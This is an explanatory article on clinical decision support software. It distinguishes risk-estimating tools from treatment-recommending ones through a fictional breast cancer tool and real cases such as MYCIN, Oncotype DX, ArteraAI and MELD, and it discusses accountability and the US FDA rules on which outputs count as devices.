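# Clinical software that estimates prognosis and clinical software that recommends treatment: the boundary and the accountability on each side

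## What a prognosis says and what a treatment recommendation adds

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for decisions about care. Some of it estimates prognosis by computing the probability of a later event, such as death or relapse, from a patient's age, test results and history. Some of it recommends a treatment, such as a drug, a dose or an operation. The difference is easy to miss because one product can do both, from the same data and on the same screen. It matters because the two outputs need different evidence, and because software that recommends treatment takes over part of a decision that prognostic software leaves to the doctor.

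Researchers disagree on where to draw the line between prediction and recommendation. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* reports Reilly and Evans's distinction between "assistive" rules, which give only a probability, and "directive" rules, which also suggest a test or a treatment. *Developing a framework for evidence-based grading and assessment of predictive tools* instead puts all predictive tools in the same class as software that recommends specific actions. The terms used in cancer research can also be confusing, because "prognostic" and "predictive" models both predict in the ordinary sense of the word. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe* explains that a prognostic model gives the expected outcome, while a predictive model gives the outcome conditional on a particular treatment.

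### Both kinds are old

Babylonian tablets from around 700 BC paired symptoms with prognoses, such as that the patient "will die suddenly". *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites this example. It is the opening chapter of the history of MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics.

They had first planned only a monitor to flag inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions. They soon saw that a program that could judge a prescription would also have to be able to choose one, so they built a consultation program instead. Stanley Cohen, the head of clinical pharmacology, also believed strongly that a computer aid should suggest therapy as well as diagnosis. A 1972 study of hospital patients on antimicrobial drugs showed the need for such help. An expert panel judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

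Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes how MYCIN chose a treatment. The program first sorted the drugs for each likely organism into first, second and third choices. It then proposed the smallest good combination and checked that it covered every likely organism, that no two drugs came from the same class, and that the patient had no allergy or other reason to avoid any of them. It recommended the first combination that passed. A doctor could ask why the program had chosen one drug over another, request the next-best regimen, or enter a different regimen and see the two compared. MYCIN never entered routine practice, which *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* attributes to the time it took to enter data, the lack of personal computers, and ethical concerns.

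In the same years, intensive-care researchers were developing APACHE, a score for how ill a patient is. *APACHE II* (1985) introduced the second version, which combines 12 routine physiological measurements with age and previous health into a number from 0 to 71. Across 5,815 intensive-care admissions at 13 hospitals, patients with higher scores were more likely to die in hospital. The output does not name any drugs. The paper presents the score as a way to compare groups of patients in a trial, or one hospital's intensive care with another's. Soares and Dongelmans (2017) go further in *Why should we not use APACHE II for performance measurement and benchmarking?*, arguing that such scores should not guide decisions about individual patients at all, whereas MYCIN's whole purpose was to guide those decisions.

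### One tool, six outputs

A fictional tool for women who have had surgery for early breast cancer can serve as an example. An oncologist enters the patient's age, the size and grade of the tumour and the number of affected lymph nodes. Every patient gets a standard treatment, and the open question is whether to add a drug. Drug A is the established choice, while Drug B is newer, slightly weaker and easier to tolerate. The developer could release any of six versions of the tool.

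| Version | Output for one patient | What the clinician still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk under usual care | Ten-year risk of recurrence: 20% | Whether anything would lower the risk, and whether to try it |
| 2. Risk under each treatment | Standard treatment alone: 22%. With drug A: 17%. With drug B: 18% | Whether the gain is worth the side effects |
| 3. Unranked list of options | Standard treatment alone; add drug A; add drug B | How the options compare, and which to choose |
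| 4. Ranked list | First, add drug A; second, add drug B; third, standard treatment alone | Whether to accept the ranking |
| 5. Single recommendation | Add drug A | Whether to accept, with no alternative on the screen |
| 6. Order placed without review | The pharmacy receives an order for drug A | Nothing beforehand; at most, whether to cancel |

Version 1 is a prognostic estimate, which gives the probability of a future outcome for patients like this one under the care such patients usually received. Version 2 is a prediction under a stated treatment, which gives the probability of the outcome if the patient received a named treatment, or none. The treatment effect is the difference between a patient's predicted outcomes with and without a treatment. For drug A, it is five percentage points. A treatment recommendation is an output that proposes therapies, as a list, a ranked list or a single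 choice. Versions 3 to 5 are all treatment recommendations, but version 6 no longer advises anyone. A single recommendation names one treatment and no alternative.

The nearest real counterpart is PREDICT Breast, a British online tool now at version 2, though it forecasts survival rather than recurrence. It estimates a woman's survival after surgery and how much each further therapy would add, but it does not recommend a particular treatment. Its text for users says that it shows how treatments "might improve survival rates" and that treatments have side effects, and it advises patients to use the tool with their doctor.

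The step from version 5 to version 6, at the other end of the table, matters a good deal. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale of clinical autonomy that includes a level between these two versions, where software prepares an order and holds it until a clinician authorizes it for that patient. Their "delegation boundary" lies just beyond this level, where software can act without case-by-case authorization. They apply the scale to a task within its workflow, not to a whole product, so the same program could fall on different sides of the boundary in different clinics. Legal categories do not follow the six versions either, as the United States rules show.

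### A claim about what the treatment would change

The 20% in version 1 contains no information about drug A. Suppose that two in five of the past patients behind that figure took drug A and 17% of them relapsed, while the rest had standard treatment alone and 22% of them relapsed. The overall relapse rate is then 20%. The patient in the clinic will either take drug A or not, but the 20% combines both groups. An oncologist who reads it as the risk without drug A underestimates that risk, and nothing on the screen reveals the mistake.

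*PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer* (Wolbink, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the baseline risk in version 3.0 of PREDICT reflected outcomes averaged across treated patients. The next version corrected for the treatment each patient had received, and predicted deaths from breast cancer and the predicted benefit of treatment both rose.

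Most prediction models do not include the correction. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) observes that ordinary clinical prediction models lack the causal basis needed to predict what an intervention would do, yet clinicians often use them to support decisions about interventions. For example, doctors now widely use genomic tests such as Oncotype DX to decide on chemotherapy, although the makers developed these tests to estimate the risk that a breast cancer would return at a distant site. According to *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*, how far the scores independently predict who benefits from chemotherapy is still under debate.

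Prognostic models are usually judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. A model can have one without the other. When Wolbink and colleagues checked PREDICT 3.1 against the records of 11,041 Dutch women aged 70 or over, it ranked them moderately well. Given one woman who died within ten years and one who survived, it would assign the higher risk to the woman who died about three times in four. But its calibration was poor, with predicted ten-year survival averaging 60.3% when 48.2% of the women survived. Both measures compare forecasts with what happened under the treatment patients actually got, so even a model that did well on both could be wrong about drug A, and the claim about treatment needs different evidence.

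### A judgement of benefit against harm

Suppose the figures in version 2 are exactly right. Of 100 women like this patient who take drug A, five avoid a recurrence because of it, 17 relapse anyway, and 78 would have stayed free of cancer without it. All 100 risk its side effects. Whether the drug is worth taking depends on how much a woman minds the side effects and how much she fears the cancer, so more data about recurrence will not settle the question.

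To turn the estimate into advice, someone has to set a threshold, the level of risk or benefit at which an action is advised. With PREDICT, the hospital can set it. *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model* (Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah, 2024) describes how the Cambridge Breast Unit uses the predicted ten-year benefit of chemotherapy, measured as the reduction in the risk of dying from breast cancer. Doctors there usually advise against chemotherapy if the benefit is below 3 percentage points and usually advise it if the benefit is above 5. In between, the advice depends more on other factors, including the patient's preferences.

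If PREDICT's developers wrote those bands into the software, version 2 would become version 5 without any change to the underlying prediction. The judgement would pass from a hospital unit to whoever maintains the code, and a woman with a predicted benefit of 4 points might never learn that her own preference could have decided whether she had the treatment.

Ranking treatments involves the same kind of judgement. Drug A prevents one more recurrence per 100 women than drug B, but drug B is easier to live with. Ranking drug A first means judging that preventing the one recurrence matters more. A pianist worried about numb fingers might reverse the order. MYCIN's rankings also reflected values, some of them unrelated to the patient being treated. Clancey lists among its criteria reserving certain drugs for more serious diseases.

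Even version 1 can contain a hidden threshold. If the screen shows "high risk" instead of 20%, someone has chosen a cut-off, and a cut-off for clinical use is supposed to balance likely benefit against likely harm. Once there is a cut-off, revising the estimate can change the treatment. Grootes and colleagues compared two versions of PREDICT using risk groups that approximate the Cambridge bands. The older version put 10,053 women in one English region at medium or high risk, which made them candidates for chemotherapy. Version 3.0 moved 3,821 of them, or 38%, to low risk. Version 3.1 then raised the estimates again, which presumably would have moved some of those women back.

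### Pressure on the clinician to act

When software shows only an estimate, such as "20%", a doctor can prescribe nothing without rejecting any advice. If the software shows "add drug A" and the doctor prescribes nothing, the doctor has overridden its recommendation. The medical reasoning may be identical in both cases, but a doctor who overrides a recommendation has a decision to explain, perhaps by entering a reason on the screen, perhaps years later to a lawyer.

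The pressure to follow a recommendation can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it is wrong or to miss what it did not flag. Even an unranked list of treatments can cause the second mistake, because an option the developer left off may never come up in the consultation. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* notes that a bare probability leaves a doctor more room to use clinical judgement than a recommendation does. Researchers generally assume that recommendations change decisions more than probabilities do, though few have compared the two directly.

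Changing decisions is also the purpose of such software. If two-thirds of antibiotic decisions in a hospital are irrational, as the panel in the 1972 study concluded, then leaving doctors more room for judgement also has a downside. Software that pushes doctors towards the right drug helps patients, but how often it recommends the right drug depends on how accurately it estimates the drug's effect and how well it weighs the harms.

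### Who answers for the output

Five parties are involved. The developer builds the tool and decides which of the six versions to sell. The hospital buys it, integrates it into clinical work and may set the thresholds. The clinician decides on treatment, except in version 6, where the clinician learns of the decision afterwards. The patient takes the drug and experiences the results. The regulator decides whether the tool is a medical device, meaning software that the law treats as a medical product and regulates as a device. The regulator may also announce enforcement discretion, which means it does not intend to enforce rules that still legally apply.

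These parties have three kinds of obligation to one another, which people often confuse. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision, whether or not the law imposes a penalty. An oncologist who prescribes drug A owes the patient her reasons even if all goes well. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, as when a hospital pays damages because its staff entered the wrong tumour size and a woman took a toxic drug she did not need. Oversight means monitoring a system and having the power to correct or stop it. For example, a hospital committee might review the tool's errors every quarter and be able to switch it off. In negligence cases, courts judge a clinician's conduct against the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances.

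A program in Utah shows how unsettled this becomes near version 6. Since January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions there, a smaller decision than starting a new drug. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the pilot's design has the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. Most requests have not reached that stage: of 2,317 between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600.

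A board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the program, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The head of the state's medical licensing board said that he and his colleagues learned of the program from the news, and 11 members of the licensing board asked the state in March to halt it. Having an oversight board does not settle who must answer to a patient after a bad renewal. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing general frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should grow with a system's autonomy, or how to divide accountability when an AI-supported action contributes to a patient's harm.

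## Classifying a system by its output and its use

To settle who is accountable for a product, one first has to work out which of the six versions it is. The product's name rarely helps, because vendors call almost everything "decision support". It is best to examine one output on one screen first, and then its surroundings.

### Five questions

1. What does the output literally claim? Write it out as a full sentence. "Of 100 patients like this one, 20 will have a recurrence" is version 1, the risk under usual care. Add "if they take drug A" and it becomes version 2. A sentence that proposes treatments belongs to version 3, 4 or 5, depending on whether it lists them, ranks them or picks one. Words count as much as numbers: "likely to benefit from drug A" is a claim about a treatment effect, so it is at least version 2.
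2. Is there only one plausible response? Ask the clinicians what they would do on seeing the result, and what else they could reasonably do. If nobody can think of an alternative, the output works as a single recommendation, even if it names no drug.
3. Who set the threshold, and why there? A cut-off that splits patients into equal thirds carries no advice. A cut-off at the point where treatment becomes worthwhile does. The developer, a guideline committee or the hospital may have chosen it, which affects who answers for it.
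4. What does the company promise? Read the label, the instructions for use and the website. If the screen shows only a risk but the website offers to find patients who need a drug, the company is making a claim about treatment and needs evidence for it.
5. Does the interface select an order? A ticked box beside drug A is a recommendation, even with no advice anywhere on the screen. If the order goes to the pharmacy unless someone cancels it, the product is version 6.

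The answer to Question 1 determines which version the system's output matches. The other answers can raise that version but not lower it. A careful buyer therefore records both the version the output matches and the version the system works as in their own clinic.

### How a prognosis becomes advice while the model stays the same

Suppose the model behind the fictional breast cancer tool never changes and always returns 20% for the same woman. The developer could still add the word "high" to every result above 15%, or make the result turn red and block the screen until the oncologist responds. The hospital could link the result to an order form with drug A already ticked, so that prescribing it takes one click and not prescribing it takes two. If the hospital's protocol gives drug A to every woman above 15%, the software need not mention the drug, because everyone who reads "20%" knows that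 the protocol calls for it.

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes two studies by anaesthetists in Utrecht of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. In the first, doctors saw only the predicted probability. In the second, they also saw a recommendation about preventive drugs, based largely on existing international guidelines. Doctors gave more of the drugs in both studies, but patients had less nausea and vomiting only in the second. That study compared periods before and after the change, without randomisation, so something else may have contributed.

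### A stroke score with a drug attached

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, lets clots form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain can cause a stroke. Doctors estimate the risk with a score called CHA2DS2-VASc. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and age 65 to 74, and two points each for a previous stroke and age 75 or over. The total is a prognosis, and it contains no information about anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent clots, or the bleeding they can cause.

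Guidelines link the score to a treatment. The 2023 American guideline recommends an anticoagulant for men with 2 points or more and women with 3 or more, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 2%. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline dropped the point for female sex and recommends treatment for everyone with 2 points or more. Guideline committees, not a software company, set these thresholds. A cardiologist who sees a score of 3 for a man with no bleeding problem is expected to prescribe an anticoagulant and would have to justify doing anything else. The software therefore has the same kind of output as version 1 but is used like version 5.

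Using a purely prognostic score to sort patients for treatment is defensible if the drug's relative effect is about the same for all of them. In trials, warfarin, the oldest of these drugs, prevented roughly two-thirds of strokes. If it prevents the same share at every level of risk, it saves four in 100 patients from a stroke each year when their yearly risk is 6%, but only four in 1,000 when their risk is 0.6%, and at that level the bleeding it causes may cancel out the benefit.

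### A breast cancer score that makes two claims

A prognostic marker distinguishes patients who will do well from patients who will do badly. A predictive marker is one for which the relative effect of a treatment differs between patients with high and low values. NICE, England's health technology assessor, uses these definitions in *Tumour profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions in early breast cancer* (2024). Its clinical experts pointed out that a test can help with chemotherapy decisions without being predictive, because women at low risk have little to gain from chemotherapy in absolute terms.

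Oncotype DX, which measures 21 genes in a breast tumour, comes with both kinds of claim. Doctors convert its score, from 0 to 100, into a risk of distant recurrence, assuming five years of hormone therapy. This is only half of version 2, because it gives the risk under hormone therapy alone and not under hormone therapy plus chemotherapy. The manufacturer also claims that the score predicts how much chemotherapy would help, which supplies the other half.

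The RxPONDER trial shows that a score can be prognostic without detectably predicting who benefits from treatment. The trial randomly assigned women with one to three affected lymph nodes and scores of 25 or below to receive chemotherapy or not. Cooper, Nalbant and colleagues (2025) report in *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions* that each extra point on the score was associated with a hazard of invasive cancer or death about 5% higher. The score was therefore prognostic within that range, but the effect of chemotherapy varied with menopausal status and not detectably with the score. Among premenopausal women, 96.3% of those who had chemotherapy were free of distant recurrence at five years, compared with 93.9% of those who did not. Postmenopausal women did no better with chemotherapy (95.8%) than without it (96.6%).

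RxPONDER excluded women with scores above 25, on the grounds that chemotherapy probably helps them. The randomised evidence for this benefit comes from stored tumour samples of 367 postmenopausal women in an older trial, SWOG-8814. Chemotherapy made no apparent difference to women with scores below 18 and seemed to help those above 30, but whether the trend was statistically significant depended on which other factors the researchers adjusted for. Cooper and colleagues call the evidence equivocal. NICE concluded that the test probably has some predictive ability in postmenopausal women with one to three affected nodes. In 2018, Pharmaceutical Technology quoted a managing director at the manufacturer calling the test the "only test proven to predict" who will benefit.

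The advice attached to a given score has also changed. According to *Practice patterns and outcomes for patients with node-negative hormone receptor-positive breast cancer*, doctors would originally forgo chemotherapy at scores of 17 or below and recommend it at 31 or above. Later trials set the upper cutoff at 25. A woman with a score of 28 used to fall between the two recommendations, but the current instructions for use place her in a group for whom "guidelines recommend chemotherapy". *Clinical outcomes in estrogen receptor-positive early-stage breast cancer patients* notes that data on the benefit of chemotherapy at scores of 26 to 30 are limited.

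Above 25, the score therefore works as version 5. NICE's committee wanted it to remain one consideration among several, not a definitive indicator. Patients and other stakeholders told the committee that such results sometimes carry disproportionate weight in practice.

### A prostate cancer test in two forms

ArteraAI Prostate is AI software that analyses scanned biopsy slides from men with prostate cancer. The FDA (2025), the US regulator of medical devices, authorised it to estimate the ten-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer, to assist doctors with "prognostic risk-based decisions". The order contains no claim that any treatment would help. According to the FDA's decision summary, the software uses only the images and sorts men into low-, intermediate- and high-risk groups. In a study of 886 patients, 3.3% of the low-risk group and 28.1% of the high-risk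 group had a metastasis within ten years. The software is version 1 with cut-offs. When Artera, the manufacturer, announced the authorisation, it described the software as a source of insights for "critical on-the-ground treatment decisions".

Artera also sells the ArteraAI Prostate Test, which it runs in its own laboratory in Florida. The sample report from Artera (2023) carries a notice that the FDA has not cleared or approved this test. The test combines the images with the patient's age, tumour stage and blood PSA level. It also uses a separate algorithm to label each man with intermediate-risk cancer "positive" or "negative" for benefit from short-term hormone therapy alongside radiotherapy. The FDA's order does not cover this output.

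The imaginary patient in the sample report has a 9% risk of metastasis within ten years and a positive result. The 9% is version 1, because Artera calibrated it on men who had radiotherapy with or without other drugs. The positive result is version 2, expressed in words. The newer guide to the report, Artera's *NCCN Favorable Intermediate Risk Example Test Report* (2026), comes closer to advice. It states that men with a negative result "could avoid treatment" with hormone therapy. For men whose doctors are monitoring the cancer without treating it, the guide also describes a flag that indicates whether their risk may justify earlier treatment.

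The evidence for the hormone therapy result comes from a randomised trial of radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Spratt, Tang and colleagues applied the finished model to 1,594 of the men and compared how many had a distant metastasis within 15 years (*Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, 2023).

| Model result | Radiotherapy alone | Radiotherapy plus hormone therapy | Reduction |
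|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (543 men) | 14.4% | 4.0% | About 10 points |
| Negative (1,051 men) | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 points |

Positive men did worse than negative men without hormone therapy and no worse with it. This is the pattern of a predictive marker; a marker that was only prognostic would separate the rows by a similar ratio in both treatment columns. For overall survival, however, Spratt and colleagues found no such difference between the groups in benefit from hormone therapy.

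The developers set the cutoff between positive and negative at the 67th percentile of their development data. They chose it because it gave the largest difference in treatment effect between the groups and kept the groups a practical size. The cutoff therefore does not account for how much a man minds hot flushes or the loss of his libido, although the phrase "could avoid treatment" implies that it does.

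### Scores that rank patients for an organ

The MELD score uses blood tests to estimate a patient's risk of dying from liver disease within three months. Researchers developed it to predict survival after the insertion of a shunt to relieve pressure in the veins around the liver. Since 2002 the United States has used it to rank patients waiting for a transplant, with the sickest near the top, but its output is still a prognosis. The United Kingdom's Transplant Benefit Score, in use since 2018, instead estimates how long each patient would live over the next five years with and without the liver on offer. The difference between the two estimates is a treatment effect.

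The two scores have different outputs, but both are used to rank patients for a single treatment. Neither fits any of the six versions well, because it doesn't compare treatments for a given patient. The first-ranked patient's surgeon can decline the liver, but the ninth-ranked patient's surgeon cannot accept it and has no recommendation to override. For everyone below the top of the list, the nearest match is version 6.

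The British score's five-year limit is also a value judgement. A 30-year-old and a 65-year-old who would both survive five years with a transplant get the same credit for those years, however long the younger patient might live afterwards.

### Where the line lies

One view is that software should be classified by its output alone, so software that shows a probability is prognostic and software that names a treatment makes a recommendation. This classification is practical because the developer controls the output and a regulator can check it before sale. It also fits the view of researchers who think the step from prediction to decision needs its own testing. *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (2006) warns that without a study of a prediction rule's impact, clinicians cannot know whether using it helps or harms. Classifying by output clearly separates Artera's products,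 but it treats the stroke score and MELD as only information, even though the stroke score largely determines who takes a drug for life and MELD largely determines who gets a liver transplant.

Another view is that a score becomes a recommendation when people act on it as one. The European Union's highest court has taken a similar line, holding that a score can itself be a decision. This view handles the stroke and transplant cases well, but it would make nearly every prognostic score a recommendation, because people almost always calculate a risk to help make a decision. Columbia Public Health's *Risk Prediction*, for example, pairs the question "Will I have a heart attack" with the decision "Aspirin or no aspirin". A developer also cannot know in advance how each clinic will use an output.

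The prostate test shows that use can be hard to predict. Wegener, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*, followed 200 Australian men who chose with their doctors whether to have hormone therapy. Thirty tested positive, meaning the therapy would probably help, but 17 of them went without it. Twelve of the 13 whose risk of metastasis was below 3% declined, compared with 5 of the 17 at intermediate risk. The prognosis seems to have influenced their decisions more than the output about treatment did. The study had no control group, and its authors included Artera staff.

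Some conclude that there is no clear line between estimating prognosis and recommending treatment, and as a description this is hard to refute. Oncotype DX moved from prognosis towards advice through a benefit claim, a set of score bands and a statement in the instructions, and no single step changed it from one kind of system to the other.

The burden of proof still differs. To show that 20% of such women relapse, a developer has to follow enough of them for ten years. Showing that drug A would reduce the risk from 22% to 17% requires comparing similar women with and without it, preferably in a randomised trial. Anyone who advises drug A must also justify accepting its side effects for a reduction of five percentage points. NICE applied this reasoning to EndoPredict and Prosigna, two alternatives to Oncotype DX. It found no evidence that either was predictive in women with affected lymph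 nodes, so it treated them as prognostic only, but still recommended both as options for postmenopausal women.

The stroke score passes the same test because trials of anticoagulants supplied the proof that the score lacked. MELD estimates which patients are most likely to die without a liver transplant, but not how much each would benefit from one. Artera's hormone therapy result comes from a randomised trial, though researchers did the analysis long after the trial had enrolled its patients. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* describes AI studies of this kind as promising but not fully ready for deployment, partly because such datasets can introduce selection bias. A buyer can ask who has proved each claim that doctors will rely on without first settling where prognosis ends and recommendation begins.

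### The fictional tool, classified

Suppose a hospital is considering a release of the breast cancer tool that shows only a risk, but has built it into an ordering system.

| Question | What the hospital finds | Version |
|---|---|---|
| What does the output claim? | "Ten-year risk of recurrence: 20%. HIGH" | 1 |
| Is there only one plausible response? | The hospital's protocol gives drug A to every woman above 15% | 5 |
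| Who set the threshold? | The developer labelled the top third of risks "high"; the hospital made that cut-off its trigger for treatment | 5 |
| What does the company promise? | The website offers to "find the women who need drug A" | At least 2 |
| Does the interface select an order? | The form opens with drug A ticked and waits for a signature | 5 |

The software gives the same output as version 1 but functions as version 5. The developer's evidence may cover only version 1, and the 20% figure combines women who took drug A with women who did not. Drug B is also no longer presented as an option, although nobody decided against it. The hospital can either remove the protocol and the ticked box or find evidence that drug A benefits women above its cut-off enough to justify the side effects.

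Probably the most common mistake in such exercises is to read high risk as high benefit. That inference works only if the treatment's relative effect persists in the high-risk group, and someone has to check that it does. The opposite mistake is to read "no significant benefit" as "no benefit". For men with a negative result on Artera's test, the confidence interval around the 0.5-point reduction ran from 2.8 points of harm to 3.7 points of benefit. On its website for patients, Artera quotes a man who says that the test "revealed that I could avoid ADT" (hormone therapy), which is a more certain conclusion than the interval supports.

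Buyers may also assume that approval of one output covers another, especially when two products have names as similar as ArteraAI Prostate and the ArteraAI Prostate Test. Classifications also go out of date as products gain new claims. Imaging Technology News' *Prostate Test Enhanced with New Insights for Higher Risk Patients* (2025) reported that Artera had extended its laboratory test to identify men likely to benefit from another drug, abiraterone. In October 2026, Decipher, a genomic test for prostate cancer, gained a claim to predict benefit from hormone therapy, according to The Cancer Letter's *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (2026). The claim was based on a retrospective analysis of a randomised trial. A hospital that had classified Decipher as prognostic in September would have needed to review that classification.

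## United States rules: which outputs are regulated as devices

A developer who wants to sell the breast cancer tool in the United States first has to know whether the law treats it as a medical device, because a device may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the first sale. A ranked list of drugs can fall outside device law altogether, while the single figure "20%" counts as a device for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements. The rules therefore do not tighten steadily from version 1, the bare risk, to version 6, the order placed without review.

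In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The test for this exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the test. The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, and the only change was a minor correction that removed a leftover reference to urgent decisions. The guidance is not binding, so a developer may take a different approach that satisfies the statute.

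### The four criteria

Software must meet all four criteria to escape device regulation under this section:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
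3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Criterion 1 often determines whether software is a device, regardless of its output. Software fails the criterion if it analyses an image, such as a scanned slide, or a pattern, such as the readings of a continuous glucose monitor or a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine. A pathologist's written report and a single laboratory glucose result are medical information, so software can analyse them and still pass. ArteraAI Prostate fails because it analyses scanned biopsy slides, even though it only estimates prognosis. The fictional breast cancer tool passes because the oncologist types in the tumour's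 size and grade. If the tool measured the tumour from a scan, all six versions would be devices.

Criterion 2 also concerns inputs. In 2022 the FDA limited the patient information that qualifies to the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Cooley's *FDA latest twist on digital health oversight brings big shift* (2023), a law firm's commentary, objected that this could exclude AI that draws on data doctors tend to overlook. Under the looser 2026 guidance, information can qualify even if clinicians do not commonly discuss it, as long as well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines or peer-reviewed studies, support its relevance to the patient's care.

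Under Criterion 3, the user must be a health professional, which includes nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device. For professionals, the FDA accepts software that offers information and options, such as a list of treatments, ranked or unranked. It does not accept a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", because in its view this does not support or provide a recommendation in the statute's sense.

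To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers state in plain language who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Disclosure does not satisfy the criterion if the decision is urgent, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check anything. The FDA bases this on automation bias, which it expects to increase when people are short of time.

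In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a comparison of the old and new guidance, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write that the 2022 disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet". The new guidance lets developers summarize their general approach and advises them not to overload the reader. This helps companies with proprietary algorithms but leaves clinicians with less to review.

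Software that meets all four criteria can still be regulated as a device. The health secretary can bring a type of software back under device law, after notice and a comment period, by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Software that meets the statutory definition of the highest-risk class of device cannot use the exemption.

### Why a risk score is a device and a ranked drug list is not

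The 2022 guidance stated that software identifying "a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" gave a specific output and so failed criterion 3. On that reading, version 1 of the breast cancer tool was a device, while version 4, which ranks the treatments, could meet the criterion.

This is nearly the opposite of sorting the versions by how much each takes over from the doctor. The FDA was in effect counting options, on the reasoning that a list, unlike a single result, gives the clinician something to choose between. That reasoning works for treatments but poorly for probabilities, because a ranked list of treatments steers the oncologist towards a treatment and a bare "20%" does not.

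In 2026, the FDA deleted the statement about risk scores but did not add one saying that they meet criterion 3. It kept the rule that a specific output or directive fails criterion 3, and added that it intends to exercise enforcement discretion if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Several of its examples of software covered by this discretion are risk scores. Faruq and Deoras (2026) describe all of these examples as meeting all the criteria "except for Criterion 3" in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, their slides for an FDA webinar.

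Such software therefore remains a device in law. The immediate result for the developer is the same as an exemption, but the FDA can withdraw its discretion without action by Congress. Gonzalez and Newberger could not see why the agency chose this route instead of reading criterion 3 more broadly. The agency had also made the change without asking for public comment, so future leaders might feel free to reverse it just as quickly. A company that sells a ranked list is more secure because its exemption comes from the statute.

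The FDA never defines "one clinically appropriate" option, and its examples are inconsistent. A probability of a heart attack isn't an option. The webinar slides replace "option" with "output", which fits a risk score better, but almost any program that names a single drug also has one output.

The treatment examples are no easier. One program the FDA tolerates recommends a specific antibiotic, although several would work for many infections. Another assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. Since both courses exist, the FDA presumably means that only one is appropriate for a given patient. But a developer could say that of any single recommendation, because the software is meant to find the right treatment for each patient.

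The guidance comes closest to defining when there is only one option in an example about diagnosis, where software may present a single answer "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". Applied to treatment, that test would cover only a drug with no reasonable alternative. Drug A would not qualify, because an oncologist could sensibly choose drug B or no added drug. The guidance also does not specify who decides that there is only one option, or what happens when a rival drug comes on the market.

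Small differences in wording also matter. The FDA treats software as exempt if it identifies a patient as being in the population for which the agency has approved a particular cancer drug and also meets criterion 4. Software that says "This patient is within the approved population for drug A" can therefore be exempt, while software that says "add drug A" is a device, although many oncologists would probably respond to both in the same way.

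### What decides the matched examples

For many of the example programs that the FDA tolerates, the guidance also describes a nearly identical one that the FDA would actively regulate. The first two rows below show such pairs. The third compares an exempt program with a regulated one from another part of the guidance.

| Exempt or tolerated | Actively regulated | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant (tolerated) | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements | Urgency |
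| A named antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics (tolerated) | The same, with spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Type of input |
| A ranked list of cancer drugs, with the studies behind it (exempt) | A ranked list of depression treatments, without the full studies | Whether the clinician can review the basis |

Both programs in the first row estimate the risk of death, so the difference between prognosis and treatment does not explain why only one is regulated. The tolerated program helps the patient and the transplant team plan before the operation. The regulated program is meant to trigger immediate escalation of care, and Faruq and Deoras give criterion 4 as the reason it fails. Its near real-time measurements would apparently fail criterion 1 too, though the slides do not list that. The tolerated program would lose its protection if it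 used medical images, or genomic data without an accepted role in such predictions.

It is unclear how far ahead a program must predict to avoid regulation. The FDA tolerates a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but regulates one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that developers cannot tell which time frames in between are acceptable. The regulated list also includes a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings such as heart rate and blood oxygen. The FDA calls that decision time-critical without giving a time frame.

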